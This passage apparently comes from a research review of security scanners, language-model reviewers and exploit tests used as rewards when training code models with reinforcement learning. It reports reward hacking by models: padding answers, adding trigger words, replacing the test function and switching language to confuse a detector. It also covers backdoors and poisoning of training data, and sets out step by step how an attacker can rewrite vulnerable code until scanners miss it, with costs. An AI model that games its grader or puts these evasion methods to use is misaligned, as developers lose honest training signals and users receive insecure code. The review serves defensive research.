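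All of this assumes that two equally rewarded kinds of code keep their ratio, here five to one, but real updates may not preserve it. Moya and colleagues analyse a simple policy with one adjustable number for each kind of response, and find that training favours whichever of two equally rewarded kinds is already more common. Under that rule, unflagged insecure code in the example would shrink to about 3% by the time flagged code had fallen to 1%. On a task where the policy started with 10% secure code and 50% unflagged insecure code, the secure code would shrink to 3% instead. Moya's team does not claim that every neural network behaves this way.

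### When insecure code passes more tests

The example also assumes that secure and insecure code pass the tests equally often. If secure code instead passes 90% of the time and unflagged insecure code passes 95%, their average rewards are 0.95 and 0.975. If 17% of the code is unflagged insecure code at the start and the rest is secure, the insecure share would reach half after 62 rounds and 90% after 147. Throughout training, the average reward would rise and the scanner would flag nothing.

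Insecure code could pass tests at a higher rate because it is often shorter and because a strict input check can reject something that a test expects the program to accept. A small difference of this kind could explain why security fell so sharply when Yao's team trained on database tests alone. If secure code passes more often instead, the share of unflagged insecure code shrinks by the same calculation.

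### Repeatable and random misses

A scanner with a fixed version and fixed settings normally gives the same verdict on the same code every time, so its misses repeat. If another scanner also had a recall of 80% but missed vulnerabilities at random, every insecure program would earn 0.5 four times in five and 1 otherwise, an average of 0.6. Secure code earns 1, so training would push the share of insecure code towards zero, whatever form the vulnerabilities took. Even if this scanner missed 60% of vulnerabilities, insecure code would earn only 0.8 on average. Repeatable misses do more harm because one form of the vulnerability earns full reward every time, and the policy can learn to write that form.

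In research on graders, a wrongly accepted answer is a false positive, because a positive result is a pass. For a scanner, a positive result is a warning, so the same mistake is a false negative. The term "false pass" avoids this confusion.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and repeatable errors by training two models to add and subtract decimals. With a correct grader, the models improved from about 20% correct to 90%. Moderate random errors slowed this down but hardly changed the final result. Repeatable false passes did lasting damage:

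- When the grader accepted answers that were merely close, it was soon accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and improvement stopped.
- When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", improvement also stopped early. The models could add the word and still do the sum.
- When it accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed almost to zero. The models learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result.

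The number of errors a grader made at the start did not predict how much damage it did. A grader that accepted close answers on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. Similarly, a scanner's initial recall does not fully predict which vulnerabilities will remain after training.

Repeatable false rejections, the equivalent of a scanner's false alarms, mostly delayed training because the models learned to avoid whatever the grader rejected, though not always in the intended way. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

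Egashira's team mentioned static checkers as a source of repeatable errors but tested only arithmetic, with hand-designed errors. When a scanner is combined with good tests, training seems more likely to plateau than collapse, because the tests still reward working code.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that training logs alone are not enough to detect the scanner's misses, even if the logs include every prompt, response and reward and the policy's internal parameters at each step. Their proof compares a case where every response the grader accepts is correct with one where some accepted responses are wrong. The grader gives the same rewards in both cases, so the policy receives the same updates and the logs are identical. A monitor that uses only the logs must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

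By the same reasoning, no automatic correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct responses.

This applies readily to scanners, but vulnerabilities they don't flag can still be detected. The record contains the policy's code, and a security expert who reads it can recognise SQL injection using knowledge that did not come from the grader.

Moya's team also trained a small model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it earned the same full reward as a correct answer. The team first fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but would pass the grader, and 40% would fail. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses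 to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, and nearly all the others copied the hint.

Scanner misses could have a far smaller effect, because an unflagged vulnerability may be no easier to write than secure code, whereas copying a hint is much easier than following the rules. The researchers also tested a remedy. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to discourage wrong ones, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

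### A real test suite with gaps

The damage was much smaller in a study that used the natural faults of a real test suite. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks under two rewards. One used the original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through, and the other used about 105 different tests per task. Everything else was the same, and each version ran five times for 400 steps. Zhang registered the main comparisons in advance, which left less room to pick favourable results.

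On new tasks, the model trained with the weaker tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. Yet many of the programs rewarded under the weaker tests were faulty. On tasks where Zhang had found gaps before training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Some of these failures came from faults in the larger set. Zhang classified all 2,821 failing programs under written rules and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong, with a plausible range of 36.4% to 60.5%.

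The share of false passes did not grow during the 400 steps or in 800-step runs with two other small models, although a modest rise could have gone undetected in one of those models. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, so training seems to have preserved existing errors without teaching new ones. The lack of growth fits the worked example, in which unflagged code keeps a stable share once the flagged code is gone. It is evidence against the steady growth in the second calculation, at least for small models and short runs.

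Scanner misses might be easier for a policy to learn than gaps in tests, though Zhang's experiment did not test this. A weak test suite accepts particular wrong programs on particular tasks, and in the largest group of errors Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. A faulty library summary has the same effect on every task that uses the library, so a single habit could earn full reward across many tasks.

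Zhang also found a way to predict, before training, where false passes would occur. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang measured how many of those that passed the weaker tests failed the larger set. This score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training. A developer could do something similar for a scanner by having experts check the untrained model's unflagged programs, which would show where other checks are most needed.

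### Lenient errors and strict errors

Missed vulnerabilities make the reward too lenient, and false alarms make it too strict. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on a task where software can calculate the true score. In this task, a set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a model has to explain which features determined the decision. The team trained 4-billion-parameter models on several faulty graders and used an exact grader to track the models' real performance.

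One lenient grader checked whether the features a model listed were enough to determine the decision, but not whether all of them mattered. The model learned to pad its list with irrelevant features. By the end of training, the lenient grader scored it at 0.94, while its true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact grader instead raised the true score to 0.87.

To compare graders fairly, the researchers measured how often each one preferred the worse of two answers, and adjusted for training steps in which every attempt received the same reward. For the same amount of error, lenient graders did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. In a second set of runs with different software, the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The padding grader did some harm in all ten repeat runs, and clear harm in seven,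 but always less than half as much as in the original runs.

Arunkumar's team also cites an experiment on school mathematics in which false rejections did more harm than false passes. The errors there were random, so a policy had no consistent false pass to exploit, which may explain the difference.

These results give limited support to Yao's decision to build a detector that favours soundness, because the models in Arunkumar's study wrote no code and padding a list was easy for them to discover. A policy might never discover the vulnerable code that a scanner misses, in which case the miss would do no harm in training.

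Another faulty grader checked only whether the model stated the right decision. Nearly every answer soon earned full marks, as at the end of the worked example, and in the original run the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. In one repeat run, the model still finished 0.094 below the one trained on the exact grader, about as much damage as padding caused there. A policy can therefore get worse in ways its grader does not measure, even when the reward no longer pushes it in any direction.

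### Penalizing or discarding flagged code

The worked example gives flagged attempts a lower reward. A developer could instead discard them before the update. In that example, the policy would then keep writing flagged code 40% of the time, because the remaining attempts all earn 1 and have an advantage of zero. If some of the remaining attempts failed their tests, discarding would reinforce the unflagged code that passed, but it would not directly discourage the flagged code.

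*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended task), compared the two methods. In the benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model could cheat on programming problems by replacing the function that ran the tests. Models trained without intervention cheated 79% of the time. With a perfect detector, penalties reduced this to about 0% and discarding to 0.9%, and neither harmed coding performance.

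Discarding cheating attempts fell slightly short because some attempts replaced the test function but also solved the problem. These did not count as cheating, so they stayed in training and preserved the habit of replacing the function. A scanner could create a similar problem if the same habit sometimes produces code that it flags and sometimes code that it doesn't flag.

The difference between penalizing and discarding flagged attempts was larger with imperfect detectors. Across all settings, cheating rose above 20% in four runs that used discarding and one that used penalties. One detector, a language-model judge, classified only about half of the attempts correctly during training but caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalties based on its verdicts still protected against cheating, whereas two of the three runs that discarded attempts ended in cheating. The drawback of penalties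 was that they reduced coding performance somewhat more when the detector was inaccurate, because they also punished honest attempts.

The benchmark's results support using penalties, but they come from one small model, one obvious form of cheating and three runs per setting. A developer using CodeQL and Semgrep should also expect less encouraging results, because the two scanners together found only 58% of the vulnerabilities in the GPT-4o programs, far below the judge's recall.

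Penalties can also be too small. In one of the benchmark's failed runs, cheating attempts earned more than the average even after the penalty, so training reinforced them. A weighted sum can do this with flagged code. Consider 16 attempts at a hard task, with all-or-nothing tests and equal weights:

| Attempts | Tests | Scanner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | No warning | 1 |
| 7 | Pass | Warning | 0.5 |
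| 4 | Fail | No warning | 0.5 |
| 4 | Fail | Warning | 0 |

The average reward is 0.41, so the seven attempts that work but are flagged have a positive advantage and become more likely. A hard gate would give them zero reward and reinforce only the secure attempt.

Neither method acts on code the scanner does not flag, and training can make such code more common. In the benchmark's runs where cheating took hold despite an intervention, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 points from the start of training to the end. There were too few runs to be sure why, but in one of them the model's responses had grown longer, and the detector was worse at judging long responses.

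### How poisoning differs in reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, an attacker can put insecure code directly into the training data. Yan and colleagues describe poisoned data made of paired samples, one with secure code and the other with an insecure replacement. The model learns to imitate its training text, so the insecure sample makes it more likely to write that code, even if it would never have done so otherwise. CodeBreaker used this kind of fine-tuning.

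In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the code, and the update only strengthens or weakens what it wrote. If the policy writes a particular vulnerability that the scanner misses once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including it. At one in ten, the chance is 81%. Poisoned data therefore has to change what the policy tends to write, or change which kinds of code it already writes get the most reward.

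Examples planted during fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, could change what the policy writes. Suppose they changed the starting shares in the worked example to 40% secure, 30% flagged insecure and 30% unflagged insecure. Training would then end with 57% secure code and 43% unflagged insecure code, compared with 17% unflagged insecure code for the clean policy. Warnings would fall to zero in both cases. The scanner would protect only against planted code that triggered warnings.

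There is some evidence that later reinforcement learning does not remove what a model learned in fine-tuning. Moya's team cites work in which reinforcement learning amplified reward hacking that models had learned earlier. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to give coding agents a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. The backdoor remained after reinforcement learning had restored the agents' ordinary coding performance. However, the attacker in that study controlled both stages of training, so the result may not hold for an outsider who supplies only some of the data.

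An attacker can also poison the reinforcement learning stage. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 planted prompts to the training tasks and left the grader unchanged. The prompts made up about 2% of the data in their coding experiment. When the trigger was present, the rate at which a 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies rose from 13.9% to 64.3%. Its general performance was 40.9%, compared with 41.3% for a model trained on clean data. The attack was meant to make the model answer dangerous requests, so it does not show that planted tasks can teach a model to write insecure code.

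*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that used user feedback, rather than an automated grader, to make a model favor insecure code. The poisoned feedback made the model choose code that skipped certificate validation more often, on 53% of multiple-choice questions. A model's choice between two written answers is easier to influence than the code it writes for a full task.

A brief search found no experiment that tested this kind of poisoned data in training with a scanner-based reward. The 43% in the example is therefore only a calculation, and real training could amplify the planted habit or weaken it. To find out, researchers could train two policies with the same scanner reward, one of them on poisoned data, and score both with exploit tests, since both might pass a scan.

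## Language-model reviewers and exploit tests as further graders

A second grader can penalize vulnerabilities that a scanner misses, unless it misses them too. Another scanner is of limited use here, because even independently built analyzers can miss the same vulnerabilities. Language-model reviewers and exploit tests differ more from a scanner, because a reviewer reads the program and can consider its purpose, and an exploit test runs the program and checks the result.

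Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested three models on SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks with their own security tests. Bandit and Semgrep flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. On RiskyPy, whose designers chose tasks that tend to trigger warnings, giving the models the warnings significantly raised the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons. But an independent check confirmed a significant gain in security in only two of them.

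### Judging intent and context

A language-model reviewer can check code against a requirement that no scanner rule covers. If the web shop's task description limits customers to seeing their own orders, the reviewer can detect that the order function never checks which customer is making the request.

Context can also show that a warning is irrelevant. BaxBench requires each web server to accept connections from outside its container, and a Semgrep rule warns about the setting that allows this. Lunghi and colleagues passed such warnings to the models and instructed them to put the task first, but the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which typically made the server unreachable. A reviewer that reads the specification could dismiss this warning, but it might not, since these models also had the specification and still followed the scanner.

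### How much reviewers find

*RealVuln* compares 15 scanning tools on 26 Python web applications built to be vulnerable for teaching or security competitions. Its creators, John Pellew and Faizan Raza, labelled 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which look risky but are safe, by hand. A report counts as a detection if it gives the right file, an acceptable CWE type and a line within ten lines of the labelled code. A tool that produces no result for an application is scored as missing every vulnerability in it.

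| Type | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Semgrep | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| Rule-based | Snyk Code | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| Rule-based | SonarQube | 6.5% | 61.1% |
| General-purpose model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 78.5% |
| General-purpose model | Nine others | 19.7% to 49.1% | 61.8% to 92.7% |
| Specialized for security | Kolega.Dev | 80.9% | 38.8% |
| Specialized for security | SecLab Taskflow Agent | 7.7% | 60.5% |

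The general-purpose models worked as agents that could open files, search them and run commands. All ten found more weaknesses than any rule-based tool. The difference was large even for weaknesses that suit taint tracking. On SQL injection, the paper reports a recall of 95% for the models and 32% for the rule-based tools. On command injection, the figures were 83% and 24%.

Pellew and Raza work for Kolega.Dev, the company whose product ranks first. They disclose this and have published their labels, the tools' output and the scoring code. Their main score gives recall nine times the weight of precision, which favours their product. With equal weights, the paper's own table puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and Kolega.Dev sixth, which contradicts the paper's claim that specialized tools beat general-purpose models under either weighting. The company also benefits if rule-based tools look weak,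 so independent results would be useful.

The test conditions may have helped the models too. The applications are public and some have published walkthroughs, so the models may have seen the answers in training. The rule-based tools ran with default settings. The applications are small, about 20,000 lines in total, and a reviewer might find less in a large repository.

Newer models do somewhat better. Hasan's *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities*, an update from the same company, reports a recall of 58% for GPT-5.5, 52% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19% for Semgrep. Appen's *Security Benchmark* uses different applications, with 141 vulnerabilities verified by human experts. The best of its 21 models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 62.4%. In both companies' tests, strong general-purpose models missed about four in ten vulnerabilities or more.

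*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion. Its agent did consistently worse than Bandit with each of three models, and it usually invented the location of the problem. However, the study used Bandit's own warnings as the answer key, so the agent could get no credit for finding a vulnerability that Bandit missed. The results therefore measure how well the agent imitated Bandit.

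Like scanners, model reviewers can also be misled by edits that leave the flaw in place.

### Tests that observe the attack

An exploit test for the web shop would send the order function a name containing query language, then check whether the function returns another customer's orders. The result depends on what the database does, not on how many variables the name passes through or whether an analyzer has a summary for the library involved.

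*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in a benchmark of 119 tasks that cover 31 CWE types in five programming languages. Each task has functional tests, which check ordinary inputs and outputs, and security tests, which check for harmful outcomes. Some of these outcomes appear in the returned value, while others need extra measurements. For example, a test detects a denial of service by setting a time limit, and an out-of-bounds access in C by running the program with a tool that reports illegal memory operations.

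Each task also has at least two reference solutions, including a secure one that must pass every functional and security test and an insecure one that must pass every functional test but fail at least one security test. This pair proves that the task can be solved safely and that the security tests can detect at least one realistic mistake. Peng and colleagues explain why they did not rely on a scanner with the example of a CodeQL rule that caught two insecure solutions, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

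The scores come from 2024 models and are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o's first attempt passed the functional tests 81% of the time and both sets of tests 50%. SafeCoder, the fine-tuning method that did badly in the later audits, also did badly here. It cut the share of CodeLlama's programs that worked from 31% to 15%, and the share that passed both sets of tests from 14% to 7%.

### Attacking code that passed the scanners

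Experts wrote CWEval's tests in advance. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, had language-model agents write the attacks instead, and aimed them only at code that two scanners had passed:

1. The researchers gathered 1,355 Python samples. RedCode, a test of how coding agents handle risky code, supplied 810. Another 424 came from CyberNative, a collection of vulnerable model-written code, and 121 from SecurityEval, a set of security-related programming tasks.
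2. They ran Bandit and Semgrep and removed every file with a warning of any severity. This removed 701 files and left 654.
3. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, read each remaining file five times. It had to look up the official CWE definition before it could report a weakness. The researchers kept a suspected weakness if at least three of the five readings reported it, which gave 394 suspects in 235 files.
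4. A second agent tried to trigger each suspect. It wrote attack scripts and ran them in an isolated container without network access. It made five separate attempts on each suspect, and the researchers counted an exploit as confirmed if at least three attempts succeeded.

The agent confirmed 120 suspects and partly confirmed another 20. It failed to trigger 208 and could not reach a verdict on 46. The 140 full and partial confirmations were in 95 files, or 14.5% of the files that had passed both scanners. The full confirmations alone were in 83 files, or 12.7%.

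These percentages depend heavily on the choice of samples. RedCode, which consists of code chosen for being risky, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed suspects. On SecurityEval, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspects. Ordinary code that passes both scanners might therefore contain far fewer flaws that this method can confirm.

The second agent also used GPT-5.4-nano, so it could repeat the first agent's mistakes, and no human expert checked the verdicts. The second agent confirmed all 29 suspected cases in two categories of weak random numbers. Pourleyli and colleagues explain that this often meant showing that the program used a generator unsuited to security, which is closer to recognizing a pattern than to carrying out an attack. They also report 1,304 container runs for 1,970 attempts. If that figure covers all the attempts, the agent reached a verdict without running any code in at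 least a third of them.

Other features of the study would make the percentages too low. The second agent never attacked the 419 files in which the first found nothing, and some attacks may have needed the network access that the container blocked. Human reviewers of GPT-4o's programs judged 30% of those that passed both CodeQL and Semgrep to be vulnerable, although that was different code. The 14.5% is best read as what this pair of agents could find in these collections.

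### What exploit tests miss

An exploit test covers only the inputs it tries. If a flaw appears for one input in 1,000, a test that tries 50 random inputs has about a 5% chance of finding it. An expert can choose much better inputs, but only for weaknesses they have thought of.

Some flaws also show up only under rare conditions. The web shop might give two customers the same voucher if their requests arrive within a few milliseconds of each other, or accept an expired voucher on the last day of a leap year. Both versions of the code would pass a test that sends one request at a time on an ordinary day.

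Other weaknesses have no visible effect when the program runs. A shop that stores passwords with a weak method behaves just like one that uses a strong one, and the difference matters only after someone steals the database. A test can check which method the program uses, but such a test has the same limits as a scanner rule.

An attack can also fail because the program is broken. On BaxBench, every exploit fails against a server that nobody can reach, so removing the required network setting lowers the rate of successful attacks without making the code safer. Functional tests catch this, which is another reason to run both functional and exploit tests on the same program.

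### Reviewers and exploit tests as feedback

A grader used in training has to stay useful while a model changes its code to satisfy the grader. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, tested this with FALCON, a system that generates exploit tests automatically. One model writes attack scripts for the functions that have changed, without predicting the correct result. FALCON rejects scripts that replace the function under attack or perform the harmful operation themselves, since these would make secure code look vulnerable. It runs the rest, records what happens, and applies fixed rules to detect crashes and signs of a successful attack. A language model judges the records that the rules can't settle.

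A record of one run is easier to judge than code, which can run in many ways. GPT-5.2 judged execution records correctly 88% of the time, but source code only 61% of the time.

In the main comparison, GPT-5.4-mini revised its CWEval solutions over five rounds, using one of four kinds of feedback. The table compares the improvement measured by that feedback with the improvement on CWEval's own functional and security tests, which were not shown to the model or used to produce the feedback.

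| Feedback | Change in share it judged secure | Change in share passing the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Model reviewing source code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Model-written tests with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The reviewer rated the code much more favorably even though it had not improved. This result is a reason for caution about *RealVuln*'s high recall figures for model reviewers. A reviewer that finds many existing flaws may still be a poor grader for a model that rewrites code until the reviewer stops reporting flaws. CodeQL's feedback led to a smaller but real change. However, the reviewer here was a small model, and a stronger one might do better. FALCON also had an advantage because the hidden tests, like its own, run the code.

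Le and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on several security rewards, including REAL's static detector, a trained reward model called SecCodePRM, and FALCON. Every model improved on the reward it was trained on, but those trained on FALCON did best of the three on the hidden tests at both sizes. Averaging FALCON with either of the other two rewards worked better than using either reward alone. These results are more informative than REAL's own comparison of detector and security-test rewards, which used the detector to score both.

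For training, FALCON gives a program a security score of zero only if one of the fixed rules detects a violation. All other programs get the full score, including those on which no valid attack ran. This keeps false alarms low, but a program with a vulnerability that FALCON fails to trigger gets the same score as secure code, just as it would if a scanner missed the vulnerability.

FALCON's gains were smaller in large repositories. On SusVibes, FALCON's feedback raised the share of GPT-5.4's patches that met the benchmark's security standard from 20% to 25%. By comparison, about 70% met the functional standard.

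### Cost

The scanner study by Pourleyli and colleagues allows a rough comparison of running time because all its checks ran on the same collection of short programs. The figures for 100,000 attempts were calculated from the study's totals, assuming the checks run one after another.

| Check | Time per check | Tokens per check | Time for 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit and Semgrep | 0.06 seconds | 0 | 1.6 hours |
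| One reading by the reviewer | 12 seconds | 7,500 | 13 days |
| One attempt by the exploit agent | 33 seconds | 36,000 | 38 days |

A developer can shorten these delays by running many checks in parallel, but still has to pay for the computing. The study also used a small model. At the prices in *RealVuln*, reviewing 100,000 programs of 100 lines each would cost about $8,300 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $1,100 with Kimi K2.5, whose recall was only five points lower. Larger reviews take far longer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the top-ranked model in Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, another test of model reviewers, took 3 hours 39 minutes and cost $56.

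An exploit test written in advance takes expert time only once per task, and it can then run on every attempt at that task without a language model. If the policy makes 16 attempts at a task in each of ten rounds, the same test runs 160 times.

### Repeatability and false alarms

Unlike a scanner with fixed settings, a model reviewer often gives different verdicts on the same code. Snyk (2026) had five configurations of Claude models review ten small JavaScript applications, five times each with the same prompt. Snyk, which sells a scanner, used that scanner's warnings as the answer key. 85% of the 158 distinct findings that matched the key appeared in all five runs, while half of the 161 that did not match appeared in only one run.

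Random misses do less lasting damage in training than repeatable ones, but language-model reviewers make repeatable errors too. In the largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting missed every path traversal in the answer key in all five runs. In another application, all 25 model runs reported SQL injection in a function that only printed the text of a query and never contacted a database.

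In all 25 runs, the models also found an SQL injection that was not in the answer key, and Snyk accepts that its own scanner probably missed it. The unmatched findings therefore include both false alarms and real vulnerabilities.

Language-model reviewers raise fewer false alarms than scanners in some tests and more in others. In *RealVuln*, most of the models were more precise than any rule-based tool. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Semgrep had a precision of 100% but found only 0.4% of the vulnerable functions. The paper's own detector, a classifier that reads code together with model-written explanations, had a false-alarm rate 28.5 percentage points lower than Gemini's, so Gemini must have flagged at least 28.5% of the safe functions. The classifier was also more precise than Gemini, but its recall was 12.8 points lower.

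A well-made exploit test should raise the fewest false alarms, because it reports a harmful outcome that actually occurred. The function that only printed its query would pass such a test. Automatically written tests are less reliable. FALCON had to reject 11% of its attack scripts in the repository experiments, and tests that also relied on a model to predict the correct result made the code slightly worse.

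### Which checks can run on every attempt

| Grader | Same verdict each time | Typical false alarm | Practical use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching scanner | Yes | Safe code that matches a rule | Every attempt |
| Language-model reviewer | Not always | Harmless code that looks risky | Every attempt if the model is small, otherwise a sample |
| Exploit test written in advance | Usually | A faulty test rejects safe code | Every attempt at tasks that have one |
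| Exploit agent | Not always | The attack script causes the harm itself | A sample |

Wu and colleagues showed with SecCoderX that a small reviewer needs little enough compute to be practical in training. Le's team also ran generated attacks during training, but they used small policies and left out the language-model judge. An agent that takes half a minute and tens of thousands of tokens per attempt is better suited to testing a random sample of the code that has passed the checks that need less compute.

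Running the exploit agent on only a sample of attempts can still change what the policy learns. Suppose the agent checks a random quarter of the attempts that pass every other grader, and triggers a certain vulnerability in 60% of its tries. If a successful attack reduces the reward from 1 to 0, code with that vulnerability has a 15% chance of losing its reward and earns 0.85 on average. Secure code still earns 1, so training favours it. Code with a vulnerability that the agent can never trigger also earns 1, however large the sample is.

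## Whether defenders can keep ahead of an attacker who knows the scanners

An attacker needs only one version of a vulnerability to pass the scanners, and can discard the versions that fail without the defender ever seeing them. But the defender can keep changing the scanners after the attacker has committed to the planted code.

### Repeated attempts against a known scanner

Suppose one in ten rewritten versions of a vulnerability passes the scanner. An attacker who plants ten versions without being able to run the scanner should expect nine to raise warnings, while one who can run it can keep testing new versions until one passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n versions passes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 90% at 22 attempts.

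An attacker needs more attempts to get past a better scanner, but each attempt costs little. The table assumes 4.5 cents per attempt, about what Cao and colleagues paid for their rewrites.

| Share of versions that pass | Attempts for a 90% chance of success | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | $1 |
| 1 in 20 | 45 | $2 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | $100 |

The attacker also has to check that the vulnerability survived the rewriting, but only in versions that pass the scanners, so failed versions don't add to this work.

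Real attempts are not independent, because some vulnerabilities are much harder to hide than others. Suppose half of them can never pass and the other half pass one time in five. The average is still one in ten, but an attacker who makes 22 attempts at a single vulnerability now has only about a 50% chance of getting it through, while one who tries a different vulnerability each time still has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. The vulnerabilities that are hard to hide therefore protect the defender only if the attacker needs a particular one.

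*Poison with Style* (2026) tested CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, on vulnerable code from a poisoned model. CodeShield flagged 75% of the programs with command injection but none of those with path traversal, cross-site scripting or poor input validation. An attacker who ran the same test could drop command injection and keep the other three.

### Adding more scanners

If three scanners each miss half of all vulnerabilities, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Shared blind spots make the real figure higher. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two detectors that judge the same input:

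joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. Among the vulnerable GPT-4o programs that Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed, CodeQL missed 66% and Semgrep missed 46%. If the misses had been independent, 30% of the programs would have gone undetected by both scanners. In fact 42% did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Correlation reduces the benefit of a second scanner, but Semgrep still caught more than a third of the vulnerable programs that CodeQL missed.

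Scanners' misses can be correlated because none of the scanners covers certain types of weakness. Suppose 30 of 100 vulnerabilities belong to such types, and each of three scanners independently misses 20 of the other 70. Each scanner then misses half of the 100, and about 32 get past all three, compared with 12 or 13 if all their misses were independent. An attacker who knows the scanners would choose from the 30 that all three miss.

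Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how well estimates built from safeguards measured one at a time hold up against an attacker who adapts. They used seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its rules. The estimates were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to settle the matter. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another. These safeguards were filters around a chat model, so the percentages do not apply to code scanners, but relying on a score measured against a single attacker is risky for both.

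More scanners also mean more false alarms. *Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Smart Contracts* (2024) combined tools that check programs stored on blockchains. When a warning from any tool counted, the combination found 91.5% of the vulnerabilities, but only about one warning in 37 was correct (2.67% precision). Requiring a majority of seven tools to agree raised precision to 36.1% but cut the share of vulnerabilities found to 6.9%. A majority rule also makes the attacker's work easier, since only four of the seven tools have to miss the vulnerability.

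Different kinds of tools may complement each other better. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), a benchmark paper from Snyk, cites comparisons in which language models found more vulnerabilities than static analyzers but raised more false alarms. In those comparisons, combining the two offset some of the weaknesses of each.

### A scanner the attacker cannot run

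A private scanner denies attackers the feedback they would need to revise their code until it passes. Suppose an attacker has tuned 100 planted items to pass every public scanner, and the defender's private scanner has a 5% chance of flagging each one. If detections are independent, the private scanner has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, chance of flagging at least one item.

This assumption fails when the items are copies. If all 100 contain the same payload, the private scanner will probably flag all of them or none, and the chance of any warning is back to 5%. With ten different payloads, each copied ten times, the chance is 40%. Small changes to the code around a payload don't help the defender much if the scanner misses the payload itself.

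On the other hand, 5% may be too low. In Cao's study, ODGen still caught about a quarter of the rewrites that had evaded CodeQL.

Even when the private scanner flags planted code, the defender still has to pick it out from the false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100,000 clean items produce 1,000 alerts, while the 100 planted items produce about five. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alert would need about 168 hours to review them all. The planted items also become harder to find as the dataset grows. Guo and colleagues report that their jailbreak backdoor needed 200 planted samples regardless of dataset size. If that also held for insecure code, a dataset of a million items would produce 10,000 false alarms, and the attacker would not need to plant any more samples.

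A scanner alert does not show whether code is poisoned. *Train in Vain* (2026) ran 33 CodeQL rules on clean and poisoned versions of 984 Java samples, and CodeQL flagged 4.3% of the samples in both versions. The poison was meant to stop outsiders from training on a dataset and did not plant vulnerabilities, so CodeQL had no particular reason to flag it. If poison does contain a vulnerability, the alert would look like one for ordinary insecure code.

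False alarms can be more common in real projects. Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Memoir*, ran CodeQL on 120 Java projects and judged 95.66% of its 865 alerts false. They built a system that uses GPT-4o and a store of past false alarms to dismiss new ones. It recognised every false alarm in the test set, and 97.66% of the alerts it dismissed were false. But dismissing every alert in the full set would have been right 95.66% of the time. If the test alerts had the same mix, the system also dismissed about half of the real vulnerabilities, which would help an attacker.

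The defender could skip the review and discard all 1,005 flagged items, losing about 1% of the clean data. This would leave 95 planted items in place. To find those, the defender has to examine the flagged items for clues.

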